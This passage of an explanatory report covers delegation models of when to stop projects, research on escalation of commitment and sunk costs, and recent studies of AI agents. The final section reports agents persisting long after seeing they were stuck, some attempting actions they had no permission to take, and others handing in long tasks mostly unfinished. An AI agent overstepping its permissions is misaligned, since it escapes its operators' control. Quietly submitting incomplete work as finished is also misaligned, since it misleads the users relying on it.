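An earlier draft of the article, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2015), concludes that delegating plant closures is never optimal, but delegating product launches may be. By the same logic, if an empire-building chief executive wants to launch too soon, an unbiased manager can still get the product launched at the right time. The manager says so when that time comes, and by then the chief executive has no wish to wait.

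### Does this contradict the case for a cap?

Grenadier and colleagues advise against permanently handing the decision to an agent who wants to continue too long. In the plant example, doing so costs head office 2.25 instead of 1.875. Guo gives such an agent complete freedom, but only up to a limit, and the principal would do worse without one. Grenadier and colleagues also find that handing over the decision at the start and taking it back at a set point is exactly as good as listening to the agent throughout.

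In Guo's model, the principal can also keep the decision and rely on the agent's advice. Suppose the principal in the running example asks the agent each day whether to stop. When he says yes, she wants to stop too. As long as he says no, she is willing to continue until month 3.9, for the same reasons that she would keep to the limit if she had set one. She then stops regardless of his advice, so the project runs exactly as long as it would under the limit.

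In the plant and oil examples, the agent knows everything relevant about the project from the start, whereas Guo's agent only has a better first guess, and both parties then learn from results they can both see. Guo compares the limit with every other way of spending the resources, including random plans, whereas Grenadier and colleagues consider only rules that fix a trigger for acting.

Listening to the agent cannot replace every rule that a principal might commit to. The choice described earlier, between a short pilot and a long programme, works only if the principal keeps her word, so a principal who only listens would have just the plain limit.

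Listening can also fail if the agent expects the principal to ignore him, because he then has no reason to say anything useful, which leaves her no reason to listen. Grenadier and colleagues find that both sides prefer the outcome in which he speaks at his preferred moment, so it is reasonable to expect that outcome. A written limit does not depend on these expectations.

### An agent who learns in private

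Escobar and Zhang study an agent who wants to end the learning too soon. He and the principal are considering an investment, such as buying another company, and the learning ends once they invest. At first neither knows whether the investment is good, and only the agent sees the evidence as it comes in. He would invest immediately, but the principal would wait for proof.

If the principal promised to invest as soon as the agent reported good news, he would claim to have it on the first day. She therefore has to delay investing after he reports good news, with shorter delays for later reports. Waiting a month to report then postpones the investment by less than a month. He loses little by waiting, and in the meantime he may find out that the investment is bad, which would save him a loss as well.

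For example, suppose the principal and the agent think the investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Proof arrives at a rate of 0.5 a month if it is good and 0.4 a month if it is bad, and the discount rate is 0.1 a month. A bad investment costs each of them 1, and a good one is worth 12 to the agent. Escobar and Zhang's formula gives the following schedule.

| Month in which he reports good news | Month of investment, with a 3-month deadline | Month of investment, with no deadline |
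|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

With a deadline, the principal invests at month 3 unless the agent has reported bad news. Without a deadline, she invests only after good news, so she never makes a bad investment, but every good investment reported in the first three months comes about 1.4 months later. The delays end after 6.9 months without news, because by then the agent is doubtful enough to want proof himself.

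The right choice depends on how much the principal stands to gain. If a good investment gains her 1 and a bad one loses her 1, she should set no deadline. If a good one gains her 4, the best deadline is about one month. Escobar and Zhang apply this to the US Food and Drug Administration, which loses a great deal by approving a harmful drug and so should accept long reviews. A company's board whose ambitious manager wants to make an acquisition may do better to allow a short period of study, then go ahead if no bad news has turned up.

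As with the product launch, a principal who only listens to the agent can't achieve this. Once the agent truthfully reports good news, both want to invest immediately, so the schedule works only if she can commit to the delay. The agent also gains freedom over time, because the earliest date he can choose gets closer to the present, whereas Guo's agent is free at first and loses his freedom at the limit.

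### When the right to interrupt changes what the agent studies

Even if the principal sees all the evidence, she may not be able to tell the agent what to look for. In *Delegation of Learning from Multiple Sources of Information*, Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova (2025) study an expert who chooses between two kinds of search. One can only prove that a project is good, and the other can only prove that it is bad. The belief that the project is good falls if he looks for proof that it is good and finds none, and rises if he looks for proof that it is bad and finds none.

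Both parties want to go ahead with a good project and drop a bad one, but the expert is biased toward going ahead. The principal can either let him decide everything or keep the right to interrupt his search and make the decision herself. Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova show that keeping this right can make her worse off, even though she never has to use it, because the expert changes his search to avoid being interrupted.

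Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. The expert gets an extra 0.1 from going ahead, and the principal gets an extra 0.1 from dropping the project. Delay reduces payoffs by about 63 per cent over the average time a search takes to find existing proof. Left to himself, the expert mostly looks for proof against whichever possibility seems likelier. When he puts the probability that the project is good below 0.47, he looks for proof that it is good, and he drops it if that probability falls to 0.24. Above 0.47 he looks for proof that it is bad, and he goes ahead if the probability reaches 0.72.

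The principal would drop the project sooner than the expert, at a belief of 0.28, and if she can interrupt, she stops the search there. Looking for proof that the project is good is then worth less to the expert, because she may end the search before he finds any. He now looks for proof only at beliefs below 0.41. Between 0.41 and 0.47 he looks for flaws instead, since finding none raises the belief and so moves it away from the point where she would interrupt. She wanted him to look for proof over a wider range of beliefs, up to 0.53.

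| Belief at the start | Principal's expected payoff if the expert decides | If she can interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.428 | 0.436 |
| 0.45 | 0.366 | 0.359 |

At a starting belief of 0.35, the expert looks for the same proof whether or not the principal can interrupt him, and she gains from being able to end an unsuccessful search sooner. At 0.45, her right to interrupt changes what he looks for and leaves her worse off. Both effects are small here, about 2 per cent of her payoff.

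The right to interrupt harms the principal only when the two parties' interests are close. If the expert's extra payoff were 0.5 instead of 0.1, he would not look for proof that the project is good until the belief fell below 0.36. By then the principal would already prefer to drop the project, so there would be no such search for her to cut short. At this discount rate, the right to interrupt can only help her once the extra payoff is above about 0.24. This contradicts the usual intuition that it is safest to keep control over somebody whose aims are close to one's own.

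Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova assume that the expert has no search costs. With such costs he would stop earlier, and if they were high enough he would stop before the principal wanted to interrupt, so her right to interrupt would make no difference. They prove their result only for fairly high discount rates, and their principal can choose only between full delegation and an unrestricted right to interrupt.

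### When one side controls the evidence

An agent with no formal say in the decision can still influence it by controlling when the evidence comes out. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies such an agent, for example a drug company whose trials inform a regulator. If he wants the principal to act later than she would choose to, his best plan is to promise to reveal everything at a later date.

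The principal in the running example would stop when her belief reached 0.143. If the agent could promise conclusive evidence about the project on a fixed date, she would continue for up to 1.8 months to get it. She would lose 0.714 a month while waiting, but there is a one in seven chance that the evidence would show the project is good, which would be worth 10 to her.

The agent's promise to disclose his evidence on a set date may not be credible, since when the date comes he may prefer to withhold it and ask for more time. Orlov and colleagues find that he can be trusted to keep the promise only if his bias toward continuing is small. If the bias is larger, he releases the information gradually, which delays the principal's decision by an uncertain amount. An agent who instead wants her to act early can't keep himself from disclosing everything at once, which makes him worse off.

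In *Accelerator and Brake*, Chen and Liu (2026) reverse the roles, so that the agent decides when to stop and the principal knows something about how much he would gain from success. She might be a supervisor who knows how well a student's paper is likely to be published, or a board member who knows the market better than the founders do. She wants the agent to continue until a certain date and then stop, and she can influence him only through what she tells him.

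Chen and Liu find that, when the two discount the future equally, she needs to speak at most twice. Before her preferred stopping date, she may need to encourage him to continue. Suppose he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that success would be very valuable to him. She commits in advance that, if it would not be very valuable, she will tell him so at month 3 with probability one half. If she says nothing at month 3, his estimate rises to 46 per cent and he carries on.

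After the principal's preferred date, she may need to stop the agent. She then advises him to stop whenever success would be worth little, and sometimes when it would be worth a lot. If he thought the two equally likely, and she advised stopping in a quarter of the high-value cases, her advice would lower his estimate of the chance of high value from 50 to 20 per cent. If she doesn't advise him to stop, he learns that success would be very valuable and continues for as long as he likes.

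If the agent is optimistic enough to continue past the principal's preferred stopping date, she only has to discourage him and doesn't need to commit in advance to a plan for revealing news. If he would stop too early, she can't carry out the best plan without commitment. She instead reveals bad news gradually, and he stops no later than her preferred date. If he is much more impatient than she is, she may reveal some of the bad news gradually even when she can commit.

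### When to take control back

If the agent wants to continue too long, when the principal takes over matters more than whether she does. In the plant example, the right date is month 22.5. If head office took the decision back at month 18 and closed the plant, its average loss would be 6.9, three times the loss from leaving the manager in charge for good. Taking over before month 21 is worse than never taking over, because head office loses the manager's advice on all the plants that should stay open longer.

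A principal who knows how large the agent's bias is won't take over too soon, since at month 18 she can see that waiting is still worthwhile. She is more likely to take over too soon if she overestimates his bias. If head office thought the manager wanted to close the plant six months late rather than 1.5, it would see no point in waiting for his advice and would close it at month 18.

If the agent wants to act early, the order should be reversed, so that the principal keeps control at first and gives it to him later. Taking it back would undo the benefit, because he would expect her to overrule his advice and would stop giving it honestly.

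A right to interrupt at any time is more dangerous when the agent also chooses what to investigate. The right helps the principal if the agent's interests are far from hers, or if belief in the project is already low enough that she would only be cutting short a search he had begun anyway. If their interests are close and belief is near the point where he switches from one kind of evidence to the other, the right hurts her, and she would do better to promise not to interrupt.

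Taking control because of independent evidence has no such drawback in the model of Grenadier and colleagues. They extend it to a principal who may at any moment learn independently what the agent knows, for example through an audit, and who then acts on the date she prefers. She gains directly when this happens, but the possibility alone also helps her. An agent who might be found out benefits less from waiting, so he makes his recommendation earlier and closer to the date she would have chosen.

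## Evidence that people and firms continue failing projects

In the models in the previous sections, the principal and agent want different things. Guo's agent continues too long because success is worth more to him than to the principal. Psychologists have asked whether people also continue failing projects when they have nothing obvious to gain. They use the term escalation of commitment for putting more into a failing project because of what one has already invested or decided.

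An agent may continue longer than the principal would like for at least three reasons. He may gain privately from the project, as Guo's agent does. He may want to justify his own earlier decision, to himself or to others. Or he may believe that the project is better than other people think, which isn't necessarily a bias, because he may be right. The principal's remedy depends on the reason. For example, replacing the agent does little if his successor would gain privately too.

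### Staw's investment case

Research on escalation began with Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business school students each played a manager in a company whose earnings were falling. The company had extra development money for either its consumer products division or its industrial products division. Some students chose the division themselves, while others were told that somebody else had chosen it. Five years later in the story, the chosen division had done either better or worse than the other one. Each student then divided 20 million dollars between the two divisions.

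Students put the most money into a division when they had chosen it themselves and it had then done badly. When someone else had chosen the division, students who saw similarly poor results gave it far less.

Staw's case has no correct answer, since a struggling division may need the money more than a healthy one. The evidence of bias is therefore the difference between the two groups. Part of this difference could be honest optimism, because a student who chose consumer products presumably thought they were the better prospect.

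Suppose a student who made the original choice gave it a 60 per cent chance of doing well, while students who inherited the choice gave it 50 per cent on average. If bad news cuts the odds to a third of their previous level, his belief falls to 33 per cent and theirs to 25 per cent, so he has a good reason to invest more than they do. But the same optimism would also lead him to invest more after good news. If good news triples the odds, his belief rises to 82 per cent and theirs to 75 per cent. Staw found that responsibility mattered mainly after failure, which fits self-justification better than optimism.

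### Attempts to repeat Staw's result

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave the same case to 365 Polish speakers, about 1.5 times as many people as in Staw's study. Participants put more money into the division that had done well, and who had chosen that division made no detectable difference. People who were better with numbers, or more inclined to question their first answer, were no less likely to escalate.

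This failure is serious but not conclusive. Białek and colleagues calculate that their sample could reliably detect an effect as small as 0.26 standard deviations, but that figure is for a comparison using the whole sample. Staw's effect concerns only people whose chosen division failed, about half the sample, and for them the smallest reliably detectable effect is nearer to 0.4. Białek and colleagues also left out a step in which Staw asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly, because they thought writing a justification would strengthen the students' memory of the case and confuse the result. But if people escalate to justify themselves, that step may be part of the cause.

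Other attempts have given mixed results. In its entry on *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, FORRT's public record of replications lists the Polish study as a failure and a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw from a preregistered experiment, one whose plan the researchers fixed in advance. Among older attempts, Białek and colleagues mention one that found escalation in simulated management decisions, one that found none in marketing, and one that found it among German but not Chinese participants. Personal responsibility may well matter in some settings, but nobody has reliably shown which ones.

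### Theatre tickets and unfinished planes

A sunk cost is money, effort or time already spent that can't be recovered. The sunk-cost effect is a greater tendency to continue a project because of such costs. In the one-person model at the start of the report, earlier spending affects the decision to continue only through what it revealed about the project.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested the sunk cost effect on theatregoers. The first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre were randomly assigned to pay the normal price of 15 dollars or receive a discount of 2 or 7 dollars. They left out six people who bought as couples and counted how many tickets the others used.

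| Price paid | People | Tickets used for plays 1 to 5 | Tickets used for plays 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets than those in either discount group. The gap was no longer significant in the second half.

Arkes and Blumer's theatre experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. They tested only for a difference in the direction they expected, and a two-sided test would have missed the usual threshold for significance. The size of the discount also made no difference, although people who paid 8 dollars should have gone less often than those who paid 13 if money already spent had drawn them to the theatre. Any discount may have made the plays seem less valuable. Going to a play that one has already paid for also differs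 from continuing a failing project, which needs more money.

Their questionnaires about a research project are closer to the problem of when to stop. In them, an airline company is developing a plane that radar can't detect when a competitor brings out a faster and cheaper one. Some students read that the project had a budget of 10 million dollars and was 90 per cent complete, and others read that it was only an employee's suggestion. In some versions the student played the company's president, and other versions were about a company called Acme.

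| Situation | Cost still to pay | Students who would spend the money |
|---|---|---|
| You are president, project 90% complete | $1 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| You are president, new proposal | $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| You are president, new proposal | $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Acme's project, 90% complete | $1 million | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Acme's new proposal | $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

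The difference between the unfinished project and the new proposal is very large, but neither of the new proposals is a perfect comparison. A student might expect a plane that costs 1 million dollars in all to be worse than one that costs 10 million, so Arkes and Blumer added the third version, in which the new plane also costs 10 million. But the company then has to pay ten times as much as it would to finish the old project. Someone who ignored sunk costs completely could therefore finish the old plane and reject both new ones.

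Personal responsibility explains only a small part of the difference. Having an unfinished project raised the share who would spend by 69 percentage points for the president and by 58 points for Acme, where the student had made no decision to justify.

Arkes and Blumer also asked other students how likely the plane was to succeed financially. Those with the unfinished project said 41 per cent on average, and those with the new proposal said 34 per cent. At these odds, spending 1 million dollars is worthwhile if a success is worth more than 2.4 million in the first case and 2.9 million in the second. The difference in belief alone could therefore make the two groups choose differently only if students valued a success in that narrow range. In the running example, this much extra optimism would lengthen a run by 0.6 months, while the agent's higher stakes lengthen it by 2.2 months. Arkes and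 Blumer couldn't tell whether the students spent because they were more optimistic or became more optimistic because they had decided to spend.

In Arkes and Blumer's best-known question, a student has paid 100 dollars for a ski trip to Michigan and 50 dollars for one to Wisconsin on the same weekend, and expects to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer attribute this to the larger sunk cost, but two of their later results make that doubtful. When students had instead won a free trip to either place, 44 of 86 still chose Michigan, about the same share, perhaps because they took the higher price as a sign of a better trip. When 181 other students answered the original question, only about a third chose Michigan.

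Sunk costs can also make people spend too little. In another question, students imagine owning a printing company that can buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for 10,000 dollars. Of those told they had just spent 200,000 dollars on delivery trucks, 77 per cent would buy it. Of those told they had spent the money on another press, only 53 per cent would, although the bargain press would improve their printing by the same proportion. Arkes and Blumer conclude that people dislike appearing wasteful, and buying a second press would make the first look like a waste.

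### How large the effect is across many studies

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results from experiments that varied how much money people had already spent. On average, the higher sunk cost shifted decisions 0.50 standard deviations towards the option people had paid for. For the 62 results about whether to continue a project, the average shift was 0.44, with a margin of error from 0.27 to 0.62.

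An effect of 0.44 is moderate. A randomly chosen person with a high sunk cost would be more inclined to continue than a randomly chosen person with a low one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if sunk costs had no effect.

The results varied widely between studies. Chance accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation that Roth and colleagues found, so the average is a poor guide to any particular decision. In decisions about whether to continue a project, the effect was stronger when a long time had passed since the first investment, and weaker among people who weren't students. Managers may therefore be less biased than the students in most experiments, but long projects may make the bias worse.

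Studies that find no effect are also less likely to be published. Roth and colleagues calculate that it would take 148 unseen studies with no effect to reduce the average to 0.2 standard deviations. That is reassuring only if the studies they found are accurate. They didn't search for the term "escalation of commitment", so their average measures the effect of money already spent, not the effect of personal responsibility that Staw studied.

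*A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pools 20 experiments on continuing projects. The sunk cost effect is large in these experiments, and larger for IT projects than for others. Researchers have often claimed that IT projects are especially prone to escalation.

Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, compared the many causes of escalation that researchers had proposed. According to *The psychology of project termination*, sunk costs, self-justification and closeness to completion had received far more study than the others. Sleesman and colleagues conclude that a strong threat to the decision maker's ego is one of the most powerful drivers, so the wish to save face matters.

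### Decisions with real money

Hypothetical questions may exaggerate the sunk-cost effect. Roth and colleagues describe a computer game by Friedman and colleagues (2007) in which players spent part of their budget to sail to an island and dig for treasure. Most players ignored that spending when they decided whether to keep digging or leave. In a field experiment in Zambia, Ashraf and colleagues (2010) sold households a water-purification product at different prices, and households that had paid more didn't use it more.

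The clearest contrast between hypothetical scenarios and tasks where people have to act comes from Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), who tested the same people in both. Białek and colleagues report that the participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in the scenarios but the reverse effect in the task. Białek and colleagues also mention evidence for the sunk-cost effect outside the laboratory, from penny auctions, where every bidder pays his last bid but only the highest bidder wins.

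Most of these decisions involved small sums, and nobody's career depended on them. They suggest that people don't always keep investing to recover money they have already spent, but they can't show what a manager does when his superiors are about to learn that his project has failed.

### Public projects and firms

Supporters of public projects have cited past spending as a reason to continue. In 1981, when the US Congress was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Denton said that stopping a project on which the government had spent 1.1 billion dollars would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Supporters of the supersonic airliner Concorde made the same argument when its costs rose far above the estimates.

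These arguments don't prove that sunk costs caused the decision. Denton represented Alabama, which the waterway runs through, so he may have had other reasons to support it. Arkes and Blumer concede this, but they find it revealing that senators expected a sunk-cost argument to persuade people.

Continuing can also be right because finishing the project costs less than it will be worth. Suppose a power station costs 10 billion dollars to build and will be worth 6 billion when finished. Nobody should start it, but once the builder has spent 5 billion, it is worth spending the other 5 billion to finish it. An agent who wants the project can exploit this by spending as much as possible before anyone reviews it. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who recommended this and expected to have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" before opponents could challenge the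 licence. The agent can then get the project finished even if the principal ignores sunk costs.

The models above assume that the principal always judges correctly when to stop. Here Congress was the principal, and some of its members wanted to continue because of what they had already spent. A limit on the agent doesn't help if the principal is reluctant to enforce it for the same reason.

Data on firms are also hard to interpret because a firm that continues failing projects too long can look more successful than one that stops at the right time. In the running example, the principal stops after 3.6 months without a success, and 42 per cent of her projects succeed. The biased agent stops after 5.8 months, and 47 per cent of his succeed. The harm from his bias shows up only in the extra months he spends on projects that have produced nothing by month 3.6, about one in ten of which succeeds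 by month 5.8.

An outsider can sometimes estimate such a figure from a firm's records. But to judge whether one in ten is too few, the outsider also has to know what a success is worth and what the firm gave up to continue. Firms that started with more promising projects can reasonably wait longer before stopping.

A long wait does not always make a project less promising. Arkes and Blumer describe a person who has waited a long time for a bus and wonders whether to take a taxi. The longer he has waited, the sooner the bus is likely to come, so he has a good reason to be patient. But in the exponential bandit, waiting without success always lowers the belief that the project is good. We need to know which of these situations a manager was in before we can call him irrational for waiting.

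### Telling the three explanations apart

The three explanations lead to different predictions, which researchers can test by changing who decides and what he stands to gain.

| | Private gain | Self-justification | Honest optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it matter who started the project? | Only if he gains more from it than others would | Yes | Yes, because people start projects they believe in |
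| Does he overstate the chance of success? | To others, if it helps him | To others and to himself | No, he says what he believes |
| Does a new decision maker stop sooner? | If she gains less from continuing | Yes | If she is less hopeful, whether or not she is right |

In most of the experiments, students managed imaginary companies, so continuing a failing project earned them neither money nor a promotion. Their answers can show that people sometimes continue without private gain, but not how much private gain adds to this tendency in a real firm.

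*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports two preregistered experiments on people who had put effort into a task. Participants were more likely to persist when they believed that a partner could see their decisions. They may have wanted to look reliable, which is a private gain even without payment. This result was not predicted, so it needs a separate test.

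*The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) describes escalation as a cycle in which people invest more after a setback to recover their losses, and may then suffer a larger setback. The evidence for self-justification is Staw's finding about responsibility and the results on threats to the ego. But the failed replication and the answers about Acme suggest that people often continue projects they are not responsible for.

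Sincere optimism plays some part, since students with an unfinished plane thought it more likely to succeed. But their estimates were only seven percentage points higher, which is small compared with the difference in what the two groups would do.

A dislike of waste doesn't fit any of the three explanations well. In another of Arkes and Blumer's questions, the student has heated two identical frozen dinners, one bought for 3 dollars and one for 5, and can eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the 5-dollar dinner and 2 chose the cheaper one. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a large replication of a 1996 study by Arkes, confirmed his results in two of three scenarios. Avoiding waste can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the two experiments on effort also persisted when stopping would have wasted nothing. They persisted more when only a partner had made the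 effort.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

If people continue failing projects to justify their own earlier decisions, the obvious remedy is to let somebody else make the next decision. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this remedy in a working organisation, because most of the earlier evidence came from students. They found support for it only under some conditions, and no support for the other remedy they tested.

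A new decision maker may still be influenced by her connection to the previous one. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) reports three experiments that created a psychological connection between the first and second decision makers. Second decision makers who felt connected to the first put more money into the failing programme. A manager who takes over from a close colleague, or from the person who promoted her, might therefore continue the project for that person's sake. The 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, which FORRT lists as mixed, also tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation.

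Even when a new decision maker has no attachment to the project, the principal loses what the first one knew. In the earlier plant-closure example, head office did much better by leaving the decision to the biased manager than by deciding without him. Replacing him would help only if his successor soon learned as much about the plant. Head office could instead keep him as an adviser and let somebody else decide.

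*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to reduce people's commitment to failing projects. Two of the most effective were making bad results less threatening to the decision maker and setting minimum targets in advance.

Making failure less threatening reduces self-justification, since an agent who won't lose face has less reason to hide a failure by spending more. Tolerating failure is riskier if the agent can also divert the money, as Bergemann and Hege's entrepreneur can. A principal can be more tolerant if they can see how the agent spends the money.

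Teaching people about sunk costs doesn't seem to help them ignore those costs. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski question to students on an economics course who had covered sunk costs that term. About a third chose the less enjoyable trip, the same share as among students who had never studied economics. Roth and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from economic training, although a few studies they cite did. In one, accountants and business students made better decisions about a property project than psychology students did.

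Minimum targets resemble Guo's deadline, which ends a project unless successes extend it. They limit an agent whether he continues for private gain or to protect his pride, so the principal doesn't need to know his motive. She still has to set the targets at the right level. A manager usually helps set the targets for his own project, and if he wants to continue, he has a reason to argue for low ones. The principal can resist this only if she has her own evidence of how quickly good projects of that kind usually succeed.

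## What makes an AI agent continue or stop

An AI agent has no career to protect and no use for diverted money, so the private gains in the earlier models don't obviously apply to it. It may still run too long or stop too soon. An AI agent here is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, that works on a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor. The software around the model, called a harness, runs these calls, returns the results and usually limits the number of steps. An AI research agent plans, runs and interprets experiments in this way, with little supervision.

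Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns agents that repair software, answer questions by searching, or do simulated office work. It shows that agents often continue when they are stuck and often hand in long tasks unfinished.

### Continuing after the evidence is in

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) blocked 102 solvable software repairs in twelve ways, for example by denying the agent permission to change the file it had to fix. Six of the blocks could be lifted only with outside help. Each of the eight models had 80 steps per repair and could end a run at any time by reporting that the work was unverified.

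In the six hopeless cases, the agents had seen enough to know they were stuck after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34 per cent of runs used all 80 steps. Kimi K2.5 used all its steps in more than four out of five runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra never did, but they still made about ten more calls than they needed. Some of the agents that carried on also tried things they had no permission to do, a tendency Chen and colleagues connect with recent incidents outside the laboratory.

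An agent might continue because it doesn't notice that its results are useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven agents that answered questions using a search tool. In some runs the tool was broken and returned only irrelevant paragraphs. The agents had eight actions per question. Zhang and colleagues asked them whether each result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation.

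The agents called the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time but kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7 per cent of questions. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right, because it often knew the answer without the tool.

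Agents are also poor at recognising that a task has no solution. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) includes ten impossible planning puzzles, which agents recognised as impossible in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9 per cent). The agents declared a solvable puzzle impossible in only 1 of 1,440 attempts.

### Stopping too soon

Agents usually make the opposite error on long tasks that can be finished. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses. The smallest tasks required exchanging about 64,000 tokens (word fragments) with the tools, and the largest about a million. Each agent was allowed more tool calls than a successful reference run had needed.

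Agents completed 90 per cent of each task's goals on the smallest tasks and 47 per cent on the largest. Liu and colleagues then looked at failed runs in which the agent had chosen to submit a final answer. In 2.4 per cent of these runs on the smallest tasks, and 54 per cent on the largest, the agent submitted its answer with less than a quarter of the goals complete and more than half of its tool calls unused.

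The runs that continued would not necessarily have finished with more time. Among runs that had met a failure, extending the call allowance by half the number of calls that do the business work raised the share of completed goals from 61 to 89 per cent on the smallest tasks, but only from 51 to 57 per cent on the largest. So a principal who sees a large task submitted unfinished can't assume that the agent would have completed it by continuing.

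Other tests found both errors in the same setting. *UltraHorizon* (2025) reports that some models submitted their results too early and others too late, so it tested them with and without a fixed number of steps. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) covers 17 models on computing tasks that took 89 minutes and cost 10.80 dollars per run on average. Agents often ran out of time after partial progress, and many that stopped early on their own had not checked their work properly. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28 per cent of the tasks, and the average model 6 per cent.

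Some agents settle on a poor approach and stop looking for a better one. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found this in 38. In 27, the agent had collected the information it needed but did not use it later. In 13, it repeated an action that had already failed. The counts overlap, so a single run can include both a search that ended too soon and an action repeated too often.

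Guo's agent wants to run the whole project for longer than the principal does. An AI agent may drop a good approach too soon and then spend too long on a bad one, and its total running time would not show either mistake. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents on research-style search tasks frequently abandon the direction they are pursuing. It also finds that measures of the agent's uncertainty early in a run are poor predictors of whether the run will fail, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell during the run whether a change of direction was wise.

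Memory loss probably contributes to early stopping. A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so harnesses for long tasks replace older material with a summary. Liu and colleagues' harness did this whenever the text reached about 200,000 tokens, which would happen several times in a full run of the largest tasks. But those tasks also contained more work and more connections between its parts, so the results don't show how much of the decline came from forgetting.

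### Training that rewards finished tasks

Chen and colleagues argue that coding agents keep going because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. For coding agents, the reward often depends on whether the repaired program passes its tests. If the reward does not fall with the computing time used, the agent loses nothing by trying again. In the earlier models, such an agent has an unlimited benefit-cost ratio and a cutoff belief of zero, so it would continue until somebody stopped it.

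This explanation fits the behaviour of agents that use up every step, and the results of *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act in one task and hold back in the other. Models did the right thing 21 percentage points more often when they should act, and no model got both tasks right in more than 60 per cent of pairs.

But Chen and colleagues did not test the explanation. That would require training two copies of a model, penalizing only one of them for each step, and comparing when each stopped. Without that comparison, the link between rewards and continuing is only suggested. Rewards may also not be the whole explanation, for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that a search agent trained by reinforcement learning largely failed to use the evidence to decide when to stop, but so did ordinary models without that training.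 And a reward for finished work gives an agent no reason to submit a task that is three quarters undone, unless the agent wrongly judges it finished.

Developers can penalize delay during training. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) does this for the text a model writes while reasoning about its next action. A small added component decides when the model has reasoned enough, and its reward shrinks by a fixed factor at each further checkpoint. Suppose the factor is 0.95 and the model has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the same action now as it would after reasoning in full. Continuing to the next checkpoint is worthwhile only if it raises that chance above about 63 per cent. The factor works like the discount rate in the exponential bandit. The method decides how long to think before one action, not when to abandon a task, so it does not show whether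 a similar penalty would stop an agent from continuing a project too long.

### Instructions from developers

A developer can also tell an agent to persist, or design it to continue when a user is silent. OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It says that if the user doesn't reply, the model goes ahead on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before consequential decisions. OpenAI's description doesn't include a measurement of how much longer the model runs as a result.

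Agents stopped sooner in hopeless cases when Chen and colleagues repeated their runs with an extra tool for handing the problem to a human and an instruction to use it for blocks the agent couldn't remove. The share of these runs that used up all 80 steps fell from 34 to 6.7 per cent, and the average number of unnecessary calls fell from 38.9 to 17.5. Many agents had apparently continued partly because nothing told them that stopping for help was acceptable. Because the tool and the instruction were added together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

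The same change made some agents stop too soon. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over a task unrepaired when the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on repairs with such temporary faults fell from 70 to 64 per cent. The smallest model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, rarely used the tool, but used it more when the harness added a reminder of the evidence so far. In a separate test on 102 other repairs, the share of hopeless cases it handed over rose from 16 to 43 per cent.

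Zhang and colleagues told their search agents that they could answer from memory, how many actions they had, what each search cost, or which stopping rule to follow. Most of these instructions changed when the agents stopped but didn't make that depend on the evidence.

- When one model, Qwen3-8B, learned that it could answer from memory, it answered before seeing any real result on 55 per cent of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures.
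- When the three smallest models learned that they had eight actions, they tended to answer on the eighth. With sixteen actions they answered on the sixteenth, made about twice as many calls to the broken tool and were right no more often.
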